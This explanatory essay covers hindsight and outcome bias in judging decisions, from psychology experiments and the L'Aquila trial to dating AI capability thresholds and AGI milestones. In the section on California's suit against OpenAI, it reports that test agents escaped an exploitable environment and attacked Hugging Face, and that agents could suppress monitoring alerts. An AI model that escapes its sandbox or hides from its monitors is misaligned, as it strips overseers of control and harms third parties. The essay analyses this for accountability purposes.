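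Baron and Hershey tried to isolate this effect by telling people everything the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated fifteen medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a heart condition had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

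Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. The true effect may be larger, because each student saw both versions and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a replication with 692 people recruited online, confirmed the effect without showing participants both versions.

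Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they ought to take the outcome into account, and seven said no. Four of the eight said they had not taken it into account, but all four had rated the successes higher.

In another experiment, 40 people rated decisions about gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. People might doubt a medical story and suspect that a physician whose patient died had missed something, but with a fair wheel there was nothing to miss. A man could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision to gamble scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he had turned it down. Taking the safe $200 scored 15.1 if he then found out that he would have lost the gamble, and 9.3 if he found out that he would have won.

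The last of the five experiments is the most informative because the unlucky person in it had reasoned better than the lucky one. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card won each of them $20. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, won, and switched to the even deck. In another, the classmate made the same switch after losing.

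A losing black card from the mystery deck is evidence that the deck has a lot of black cards, so switching after a loss is good Bayesian reasoning. Switching after a win ignores favourable evidence. But the students put more trust in the classmate who had ignored the evidence and been lucky. Among those who read that the classmate had switched after a win and won again, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. Among those who read that the classmate had switched after a loss and lost again, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

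Baron and Hershey only partly explained why outcomes swayed their participants. They thought that a patient's death during surgery might draw attention to the arguments against operating, much as a British victory drew the attention of Fischhoff's students to the officers' setbacks. The ratings were consistent with this explanation for some decisions made by physicians, but not for decisions made by patients. Some participants who defended using the outcome seemed to regard luck as a personal trait, and one wrote that a good result showed that the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

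### A negligence case with and without the flood

Courts have to judge decisions after the harm, and the law tells them to do it as if the harm had not yet happened. In American negligence law, a defendant who owed someone a duty of care is liable if he breached it and the breach caused damage. Whether he breached it depends on what he knew or should have known beforehand. Many courts use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant who fails to take a precaution is negligent if

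B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can apply Hand's formula once they know about the accident. They showed 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a drawbridge in Duluth, Minnesota. Ice or debris caught under the bridge in winter might dam the river. An operator who could raise the bridge would prevent a flood but cost $100,000 a year. A flood would do $1,000,000 of damage. The city should therefore hire the operator, under the formula, if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10%.

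One group played members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator, and six of the 25 (24%) thought the city should. A second group played jurors. They heard nearly identical testimony, but also learned that the city had hired nobody and that a barge had jammed under the bridge in its first winter and flooded a bakery. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision. Fifteen of the 26 (58%) held the city liable. In a third group, the judge also warned the jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events might have gone. Fourteen of those 25 (56%) held the city liable, so the warning made practically no difference.

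The gap between the planners and all the jurors combined was 33 percentage points, but the groups were small, and by a rough calculation the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 54 points. The participants were students who decided alone, and nobody told the jurors about the burden of proof. That instruction might have made them more reluctant to find against the city. A trial may also make people more inclined to blame than a planning meeting does.

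Jurors gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood than planners overall, but the two groups' estimates were similar among people who made corresponding decisions. Jurors who held the city liable averaged 17.8%, and planners who wanted the operator averaged 15.9%. Jurors who found the city not liable and planners who didn't want the operator both averaged about 7%. Some people may have decided whether the city should pay and then picked a number above or below 10% to match. Kamin and Rachlinski think that hindsight still drove the verdicts, which is plausible, but outcome bias would produce the same pattern.

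We can't tell from the gap between the groups which was nearer the truth, either. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may have a "foresight bias" that makes them underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. Some of the testimony in this case supports the planners, since the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous sixty years, about 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. But a retired dock inspector remembered boats breaking loose four or five times in forty years, and the bridge was a new obstacle for them to hit.

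The flood was a good reason to hire an operator for the second winter, because a flood in the first year is evidence that the yearly risk is higher than the city had supposed. The jurors who held the city liable may have drawn this sound conclusion about the river and then used it to judge a decision the city made before the flood.

### The L'Aquila convictions

In early 2009, hundreds of small tremors shook the area around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. On March 31 a government commission on major risks met there to assess them. On April 6 an earthquake killed more than 300 people. In October 2012 a court convicted seven participants in the meeting, six scientists and one official, of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

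The Italian prosecutors accepted that the earthquake was unpredictable. They accused the seven experts of assessing the risk superficially and giving residents false reassurance, and argued that some people who would otherwise have left their homes after a tremor that night had stayed indoors and died. Many scientists abroad nevertheless protested that Italy was punishing the experts for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. That charge would have been a clear case of hindsight bias, because most swarms of small tremors end without a large earthquake, and this one looked like a warning mainly because of what followed it.

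The strongest evidence concerned the official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, then deputy head of the civil protection agency. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, he described the tremors as favourable because they were discharging energy. Seismologists already knew that small tremors do not make a large earthquake less likely. Anyone who had asked one on March 31, before the April 6 earthquake, could have learned that the statement was wrong.

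In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. One of them had told the meeting that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out, which was a fair account of what seismologists knew. The court upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis, who had denied this uncertainty in public, but cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both rulings in 2015.

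Nobody would have prosecuted De Bernardinis for the same interview if there had been no earthquake. This isn't necessarily outcome bias, because manslaughter requires a death and the law often punishes carelessness more severely when it does more harm. The death toll may properly affect whether there is a crime and how heavy the sentence is, but it doesn't affect whether the interview was careless.

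### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the case under the state's laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices, not as a negligence claim. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Foreseeability may therefore matter less to the verdict than it would in a case like the bakery's, but it is still central to judging blame, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly creating the danger and misleading the public about it.

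Jurors in a negligence case have to decide whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the defendant knew or should have known of the risk, according to a review of hindsight bias in The Jury Expert. Even an unlikely harm can be foreseeable, and under Hand's formula, a 1% chance of a very large loss can make a precaution obligatory. American courts also usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact chain of events.

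How foreseeable that kind of harm was depends heavily on how one describes it. Nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack Hugging Face on those particular days, but it is much easier to predict that a model trained to hack might do so outside a leaky test environment. Plaintiffs tend to prefer the broad description and defendants the narrow one. Hindsight can influence the choice, because after an accident one can always find a category that fits it. A reasonable check is whether people in the field were already using that category, for instance in their safety policies or test plans.

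In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them with too little supervision, in an environment that was "flawed and exploitable". It alleges that the company deliberately left out protections during experiments, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already got out. If the state can prove these allegations with documents from that time, they bear directly on foreseeability, because they concern what OpenAI knew or could have known before the attack.

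The state also points to similar attacks that OpenAI and others have identified since July. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Both may help show that the public is still in danger, which a judge needs to know before ordering a company to change. They are much weaker evidence of what OpenAI should have expected in July, unless the attacks happened, or staff knew about the weakness, before then. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but the complaint's introduction gives no dates for these incidents. Only incidents from before the attack would be evidence that it was foreseeable, though 80 of them would be powerful evidence.

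OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. His statement could help either side. If the other labs had identified the problem before July, OpenAI almost certainly knew about it too. But if they had also failed to solve it, OpenAI may have been no more careless than they were, though that would not necessarily excuse it. In 1932 Judge Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, which could have warned them of a storm, even though most of their competitors didn't carry them either.

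The most useful documents would be reviews of the test environment from before the attack, including any weaknesses the reviewers listed, and the monitoring alerts from the preceding weeks, with a note of who read them. It would also help to know what better isolation and constant supervision would have cost, since that is B in Hand's formula, and whether anyone at OpenAI had asked for them and been refused. A commentary in the National Law Review on other lawsuits against OpenAI predicts that "a paper trail will make or break a company", and that "we couldn't have known" can no longer win. The first prediction seems sound, but the second goes too far, because a company might have documented a broad class of risk and still have had no way to foresee a particular failure within it.

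### When "that is hindsight" is only an excuse

A company accused of ignoring a danger can always reply that the danger is obvious only now, and fifty years of psychology research make that reply more credible. Some legal scholars have proposed correcting for hindsight bias by requiring stronger proof of negligence, or even by giving defendants immunity. Such rules would protect careful companies from unfair verdicts but would also protect careless ones.

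The experiments show that people who know an outcome tend, on average, to exaggerate how foreseeable it was. That doesn't justify dismissing a particular criticism, because people do foresee some events. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets recommended a delay because they feared that rubber seals would fail in the cold. Their managers overruled them. The seals failed and seven people died. Critics of that decision can base their case on the engineers' warning instead of on the outcome.

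One test of a fair criticism is whether it would have been just as strong the day before the outcome. The critic has to name the evidence, show that it existed by then, and show that the decision-maker had it or that a competent team would have found it with the time and methods available. The critic must also be willing to apply the same standard to everyone who had similar evidence but whose decisions turned out well. If the same warning sign appeared before a hundred launches that went well, a critic who says it should have stopped the one that went badly has to explain why it should not have stopped the others.

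A warning can pass this test even if disaster remained unlikely. Suppose an alert precedes 80% of serious escapes but also 20% of uneventful tests, and one test in a hundred leads to a serious escape. Because the alert is four times as likely before an escape, it raises the probability of one from 1% to about 4%. If stopping the test would cost $100,000 and an escape would cost $10 million, the expected loss from carrying on is about $390,000, so ignoring the alert is negligent by Hand's formula whether or not an escape follows. If an escape would cost only $1 million, the expected loss is about $39,000, and carrying on is reasonable even if an escape follows.

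The defence has to meet the same standard. Anyone who says "nobody could have known" should be able to point to what competent people believed at the time and why. The scientist who said that nobody could rule out a large earthquake could have met this standard, but De Bernardinis could not have met it for his remark about energy.

On this test, the state's phrase "ignored or missed signs" covers two different accusations. If somebody at OpenAI read an alert, understood that agents had escaped and let the tests continue, the criticism does not depend on hindsight. If nobody read the alerts, the state would have to show that a competent team would have been reading them, and that they would have stood out from the false alarms.

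## What it means to say a threshold was crossed on a certain date

A critic who accuses a developer of acting too late needs a date from which the developer should have acted. "The model crossed the threshold in March" may not supply that date, because it can refer to several different events, some of which don't establish what anyone could have noticed in March.

### One model, four dates

A hypothetical developer has a threshold for models that could guide a science undergraduate through laboratory work as hard as making a biological weapon. It finishes training a model in January. The model has all the knowledge the work requires, but it loses track of long procedures, so its advice goes wrong halfway through. In April a university group publishes free software that lets a model keep notes and check each step against the last. With that software the model could guide an undergraduate through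 the whole procedure, though nobody tries it. In September the developer's testers add the software to their tools and repeat a harmless version of the evaluation, and the model passes. The managers ask for a second opinion, debate what "guide" means, and announce in December that the model is over the threshold.

Suppose a model first had a dangerous capability in January, but no one could have elicited it until April. A test first showed the capability in September, and a responsible body declared in December that the model had it. These are the existence, elicitation, measurement and declaration dates. The model did not change during the eleven months between the first date and the last.

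The delay from January to April is not evidence of carelessness, because the method for eliciting the ability did not exist yet. Whether the developer was slow between April and September depends on how well known the new software was and how often a competent team would have retested. Unless the managers strengthened the model's protections in the meantime, the delay from September to December is the hardest to excuse, because they had the result and did not disclose it.

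Real dates don't always come in this order. Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 before any test had settled whether the model needed them, so it acted without a measurement date. There may never have been an existence date either. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, and in September that Astra had crossed it. Either announcement could count as the declaration. Outsiders may also think a declaration is overdue. In early November 2026, Cotra judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research, while the company said in its stock-market filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

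### Why later judges settle on the earliest date

People investigating a harm work backwards from it to find out how long the danger had existed. The existence date is the right answer to that question, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the date when the developer could have seen the danger.

By the time of the investigation, the university's software is famous and anyone can run it on the January model in an afternoon, so it is easy to forget that this test was not available in January. People made a similar error in the experiments with blurred pictures, but we can only guess whether that finding carries over to judgments about AI models.

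The word "could" adds to the confusion. "The model could do this in January" is true if it means that the model had the knowledge, but readers can easily take it to mean that somebody could have got the model to do it then.

Interested parties will also choose the date that suits them. A plaintiff gains from an early date, which makes the neglect look longer, while a company gains from the measurement date, because it had no test result before then. When assigning blame, it is usually most useful to start from the elicitation date and add the time a competent team would have needed to learn of the new method and try it.

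### New methods and old models

Methods of elicitation (drawing out what a model can do) keep improving after a model's release, and even a careful tester has to choose among them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try each model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a "scaffold" (the software that gives the model tools and manages its work) and fix spurious failures. A scaffold written next year might enable the same model to do more.

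Suppose that, a year after the invented developer's announcement, better software gets the same coaching out of an older model, which the developer finished seven months before the January one. The existence date moves back seven months. That change is not evidence of how well the staff did their jobs, because the software that revealed the ability did not exist at the time.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations. It also published examples of software flaws that Mythos had found. The startup AISLE then tried other models on some of those flaws and reported that even small models that anyone can download could recognise several of them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, treats this as a sign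 that models were already good at finding flaws before Mythos.

AISLE's retest is decent evidence that part of the ability was not new. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could have used small models to find the flaws, because AISLE knew which flaws it was looking for. Recognising a flaw that Anthropic has published is easier than finding it in a large program where nobody suspects a flaw.

Developers also restate old scores. The CyberGym benchmark has 1,507 past software flaws, and for each one a model has to write code that crashes the program. Epoch AI changed Claude Opus 4.6's score on it to 74% to match a note in the system card of the next model, Opus 4.7, but doesn't give the reason for the restatement. If Anthropic had found a better way to run Opus 4.6, then the model had been more capable all along than its first score suggested, but a change in scoring alone would not be evidence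 of that.

With enough extra training, almost any model could learn almost any skill, but the ability would then come more from the new training than from the original model. An existence date therefore needs a limit on elicitation, such as "with public tools and at most $10,000 of further training". Two people who assume different limits can give the same model existence dates a year apart even if they agree on all the facts.

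### Drawing a line across a gradual rise

The invented model failed in one month and could have passed in another, but most abilities improve gradually. For those abilities, the date of a crossing depends on where people set the threshold and how accurately they can measure the ability.

The best-studied example is the time horizon, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, which models usually finish several times faster than people do. METR's roughly 230 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people anywhere from a second to more than twenty hours.

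METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The probability that the model completes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% chance of completing a task of about 12 hours and an 80% chance on a task of a little over an hour. A curve through those two points gives the model about a 60% chance on a six-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task, so its success rate falls gradually, without a cutoff. A government that had set its threshold at 50% success on 12-hour tasks would date the crossing to around February 2026. If it had required 80% success, it would have had to wait about another year,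 assuming the length of task models could complete kept doubling every four months.

Even for the 50% line, the date is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that its collection has few very long tasks and that many of their human completion times are guesses. Only 19 tasks had estimated times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so few tasks were left that could show how much further its ability went.

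The top of the interval is about 12.5 times the bottom (66 ÷ 5.3), or about 3.6 doublings, which would take about 15 months at four months per doubling. Models on the trend would have reached 12 hours around July 2026 if the true horizon was 5.3 hours, or around April 2025 if it was 66 hours. At the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for the years since 2019, the interval covers about 25 months.

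More capable models are even harder to measure. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. If a government had set its threshold at 40 hours, a model could have crossed it without any measurement reliable enough to date the crossing.

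### Errors that a trend does not remove

A line fitted to many models dates a crossing more precisely than one model's estimate does, because each model's horizon limits what is plausible for the others. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about five hours. For Opus 4.6 to have reached 66 hours, the horizon would have had to double nearly four times in that period, which is hard to believe. If nine equally uncertain estimates had independent errors, their average would be three times as precise as any one of them.

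*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, describes how METR gets a doubling time of about four months from such a line. It also fits four differently shaped curves to the data and finds that they give similar values for the past but very different ones for the future. The choice of curve therefore matters less for dating a past crossing than for forecasting a future one.

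But the errors are not all independent. Every model faces the same tasks, so any error in METR's human times affects every model, and adding more models doesn't help. ErnestScribbler (2026) examined those times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from November. METR normally takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. For some tasks only a few people succeeded, and for others nobody did, so METR had to estimate.

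ErnestScribbler found that allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. That makes sense, because if one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up after eight, the task probably takes longer than four hours. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

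Other errors have the opposite effect. METR (2026) published a note in March on how much its results depend on its methods. METR is likely to have overestimated the times for the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. The note also covers a statistical mistake that METR had corrected earlier that month, and a check that excluded tasks whose text is public.

The table turns each of these changes into months, assuming one doubling every four months.

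| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the date when models crossed a given line |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the statistical mistake (METR) | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Up to about 1 month later |
| Using private tasks only (METR) | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, at 7 hours 11 minutes | About 3 months later |
| Allowing for noise in task times (METR) | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models | About 2 months later |
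| Counting failed human attempts (ErnestScribbler) | 28–47% higher | About 1½ to 2 months earlier |
| A systematic error in human times (ErnestScribbler) | 2.3 times higher or lower | Almost 5 months earlier or later |

The figure for noise is rough, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Only Opus 4.6 showed the drop on private tasks, and its lead came largely from a few public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, so the drop may just be due to the large effect a few tasks can have on the result.

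In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10%. So we know the growth rate of horizons much better than the date they passed any particular length. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

The conversion to months also assumes that every doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by estimating how difficult tasks of different lengths are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so the crossing dates for the three-minute and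 30-minute thresholds should be close together.

### How late should tests be expected to be?

Even good tests take time to catch up with a model's abilities. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a simulation to study how testing falls behind. It separates two failures: bias, the gap between how dangerous a model is and how dangerous the tests make it look, and lag, the delay between the crossing of a threshold and the first test that reveals it.

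In the simulation, danger runs from 0 to 10 and rises by one point with each step of AI progress. The threshold is at 5. Each test looks for a particular level of danger and cannot reveal more danger than the model has. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has revealed. Tests are more sensitive on some parts of the scale than on others, because evaluators have built more or better ones there. The probability that the evaluators never notice the crossing, even when danger has reached 10, is

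P(miss) = e^(−A),

where A is the total sensitivity between the threshold and 10.

A weak set of tests might have a sensitivity of 0.5 at every point on the scale. Then A is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the evaluators miss the crossing about 8% of the time. When they notice it, they are 1.5 steps late on average. With tests four times as sensitive, they almost never miss the crossing and are half a step late on average. The weak tests also underestimate danger by about two points, and the strong ones by about half a point.

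The results get much worse if the evaluators have built few tests for the most dangerous abilities. Suppose sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. For the weak tests, A is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 41%. For the strong tests, it is still only about 9%, because they usually detect the crossing between levels 5 and 6. If the threshold lies well inside the poorly tested region, both sets miss it more than 80% of the time.

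Bias and lag can call for different remedies. If evaluators put nearly all their effort into tests above the threshold, they have a good chance of eventually noticing the crossing, but they badly underestimate the danger before it happens and get little warning. If they test only for dangers close to what current models can do, their estimates fall further behind the actual danger over time. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting effort between the two kinds of test.

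Some delay between the existence and measurement dates is normal, since even the strong tests in the simulation were late. A later judge who treats every such delay as negligence expects developers to have tests that none of them has. But the judge can't use the simulation to decide how much delay is too much, because its numbers are invented. Bova and colleagues looked at real evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and concluded that they could not readily work out how sensitive either set was.

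The simulation also leaves out false alarms, so its tests can detect a crossing late but never early. A real test can indicate a crossing too early, for instance if the model has already seen the answers. Even when a test detects a crossing promptly, the declaration may come late. One barrier that Bova and colleagues list is motivated reasoning, in which staff facing a deadline dismiss the first warnings as false positives.

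### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Some thresholds cover more than one ability, and AI may gain them at different times. To attack a computer system, a hacker has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner would forbid. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both. When Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in June 2026, it found clear support for a leap only in writing exploits.

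Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, models would have reached its score in about November 2026, but Mythos Preview came out in April.

Epoch AI had no flaw-finding benchmark that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise may partly reflect increased spending, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on running them.

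The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests that earlier AI tools might have been able to find many of the same flaws as Mythos. Curl's maintainers had reportedly searched the code with several AI tools before they got access to Mythos, which then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But curl is among the most carefully checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too, and that Mythos was better mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and judged more accurately which flaws were serious.

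The evidence supports a date of about April 2026 for the jump in writing exploits, and an earlier but unknown date for much of the ability to find flaws. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from IAPS, also places part of the progress earlier. It describes models' cyber abilities as already sophisticated throughout 2025, with a notable jump in February 2026 with Opus 4.6. The size of the jump also depends on the type of test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports continued improvement on exercises in which a model hunts for hidden text in a vulnerable system, but significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

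OpenAI's Critical threshold can be reached in two ways. One requires a model to both find flaws and exploit them, so a model that reaches the threshold this way crosses it on the date it gains the second of these abilities. A critic who dated the danger from the first model that could recognise flaws would be counting only one of the two required abilities.

Some people arguing about Mythos were talking about different versions of it. Anthropic had an early version, which was roughly as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a much stronger one, which it gave to its partners on April 7. Some testers had used the early version, and people who cited their results to show that Mythos was nothing special were right about that version. The time horizon for Mythos that METR added to its public list on May 8 was also for the early version.

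## How AI milestones have been renamed after they were reached

Two people who agree on everything a model did may still date a milestone years apart because they define it differently. Often the definition has changed since someone proposed the milestone. Relabelling means changing what a word such as "intelligence" covers after a machine has met the earlier definition.

People relabel AI milestones in two ways. They may stop counting an achievement as AI once a machine manages it, which postpones the milestone, sometimes indefinitely. Computer scientists call this the "AI effect". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised a summary of it that he credited to the programmer Larry Tesler: AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. People may also move a milestone into the past by deciding that an older system had already reached it, as when someone announces that general intelligence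 arrived years ago and nobody noticed.

### Chess

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how to program a computer to play chess. He wrote that most people believed good chess required thought, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. This belief was natural because, as the essay *The AI Progress Paradox* points out, the only known chess players were people, who could do many other things too.

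In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat every human at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second but could not hold a conversation. Hofstadter had already changed his mind about chess in 1996, when Deep Blue won one game of a match that it went on to lose. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

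John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, complained in 1997 that chess programmers had pursued victories instead of understanding, as if geneticists had spent decades breeding fruit flies to race. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, chess suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence. Most people had taken the second of Shannon's two options, which was to narrow their concept of thinking.

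### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He also expected the use of words to change so much by the end of the century that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

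Some philosophers rejected the Turing test long before a machine could pass it. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions perfectly by following a rulebook. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length. Both argued that good answers would not prove understanding.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). After five minutes, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Jones and Bergen had told the two modern models to play a particular kind of person. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 scored 36%.

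That lower score still fits Turing's prediction that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, since judges who mistake the machine for the human 36% of the time are right 64% of the time. Many people now take passing to mean that judges do no better than chance. By that stricter standard, GPT-4.5 passed only with the right prompt.

Scientific American notes that the result barely made the news. People who accepted Searle's or Block's arguments had no reason to be impressed, but not everyone did, and the Turing test had been the main benchmark for machine intelligence since 1950.

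### Artificial general intelligence

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on new technology and international security. He meant systems that equalled or surpassed the human brain in complexity and speed, could reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. The term caught on in the 2000s among researchers who wanted a name for systems with broader abilities than a champion chess program.

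Later definitions of AGI set different requirements. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In February 2023 the company described it as AI that is generally smarter than humans. That May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed defining it as intelligence that is flexible, general, and at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus reports that Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who helped establish the term, accepted his wording. He objects that the charter's definition leaves out generality, because a company could meet it by replacing every job with a separate specialised program.

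Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also published concrete tests, such as explaining the characters' motives in a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and translating written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Because they published the tests in advance, others could hold them to those criteria as models improved.

In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that leading language models could competently do almost any information task that people could put into words and score. They expected later generations to recognise these models as the first AGI, just as people now recognise ENIAC, built in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Marcus called this a premature declaration of victory, because the models still made up facts in biographies and played illegal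 chess moves.

### A definition with money attached

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gave both companies a financial interest in the meaning of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows its wording from 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI could gain from an early date for AGI and Microsoft from a late one.

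The charter's definition was too vague to settle a dispute like that. According to documents reported by the news site The Information in 2024, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Marcus replied that by this standard the iPhone was AGI long ago. The profit test is absurd as a definition of intelligence, but the companies needed a test for their contract that accountants could apply.

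In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made the declaration matter less by letting Microsoft keep rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 even if AGI came first. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean the AGI clause no longer has any effect.

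OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a little over four months later. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger but a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

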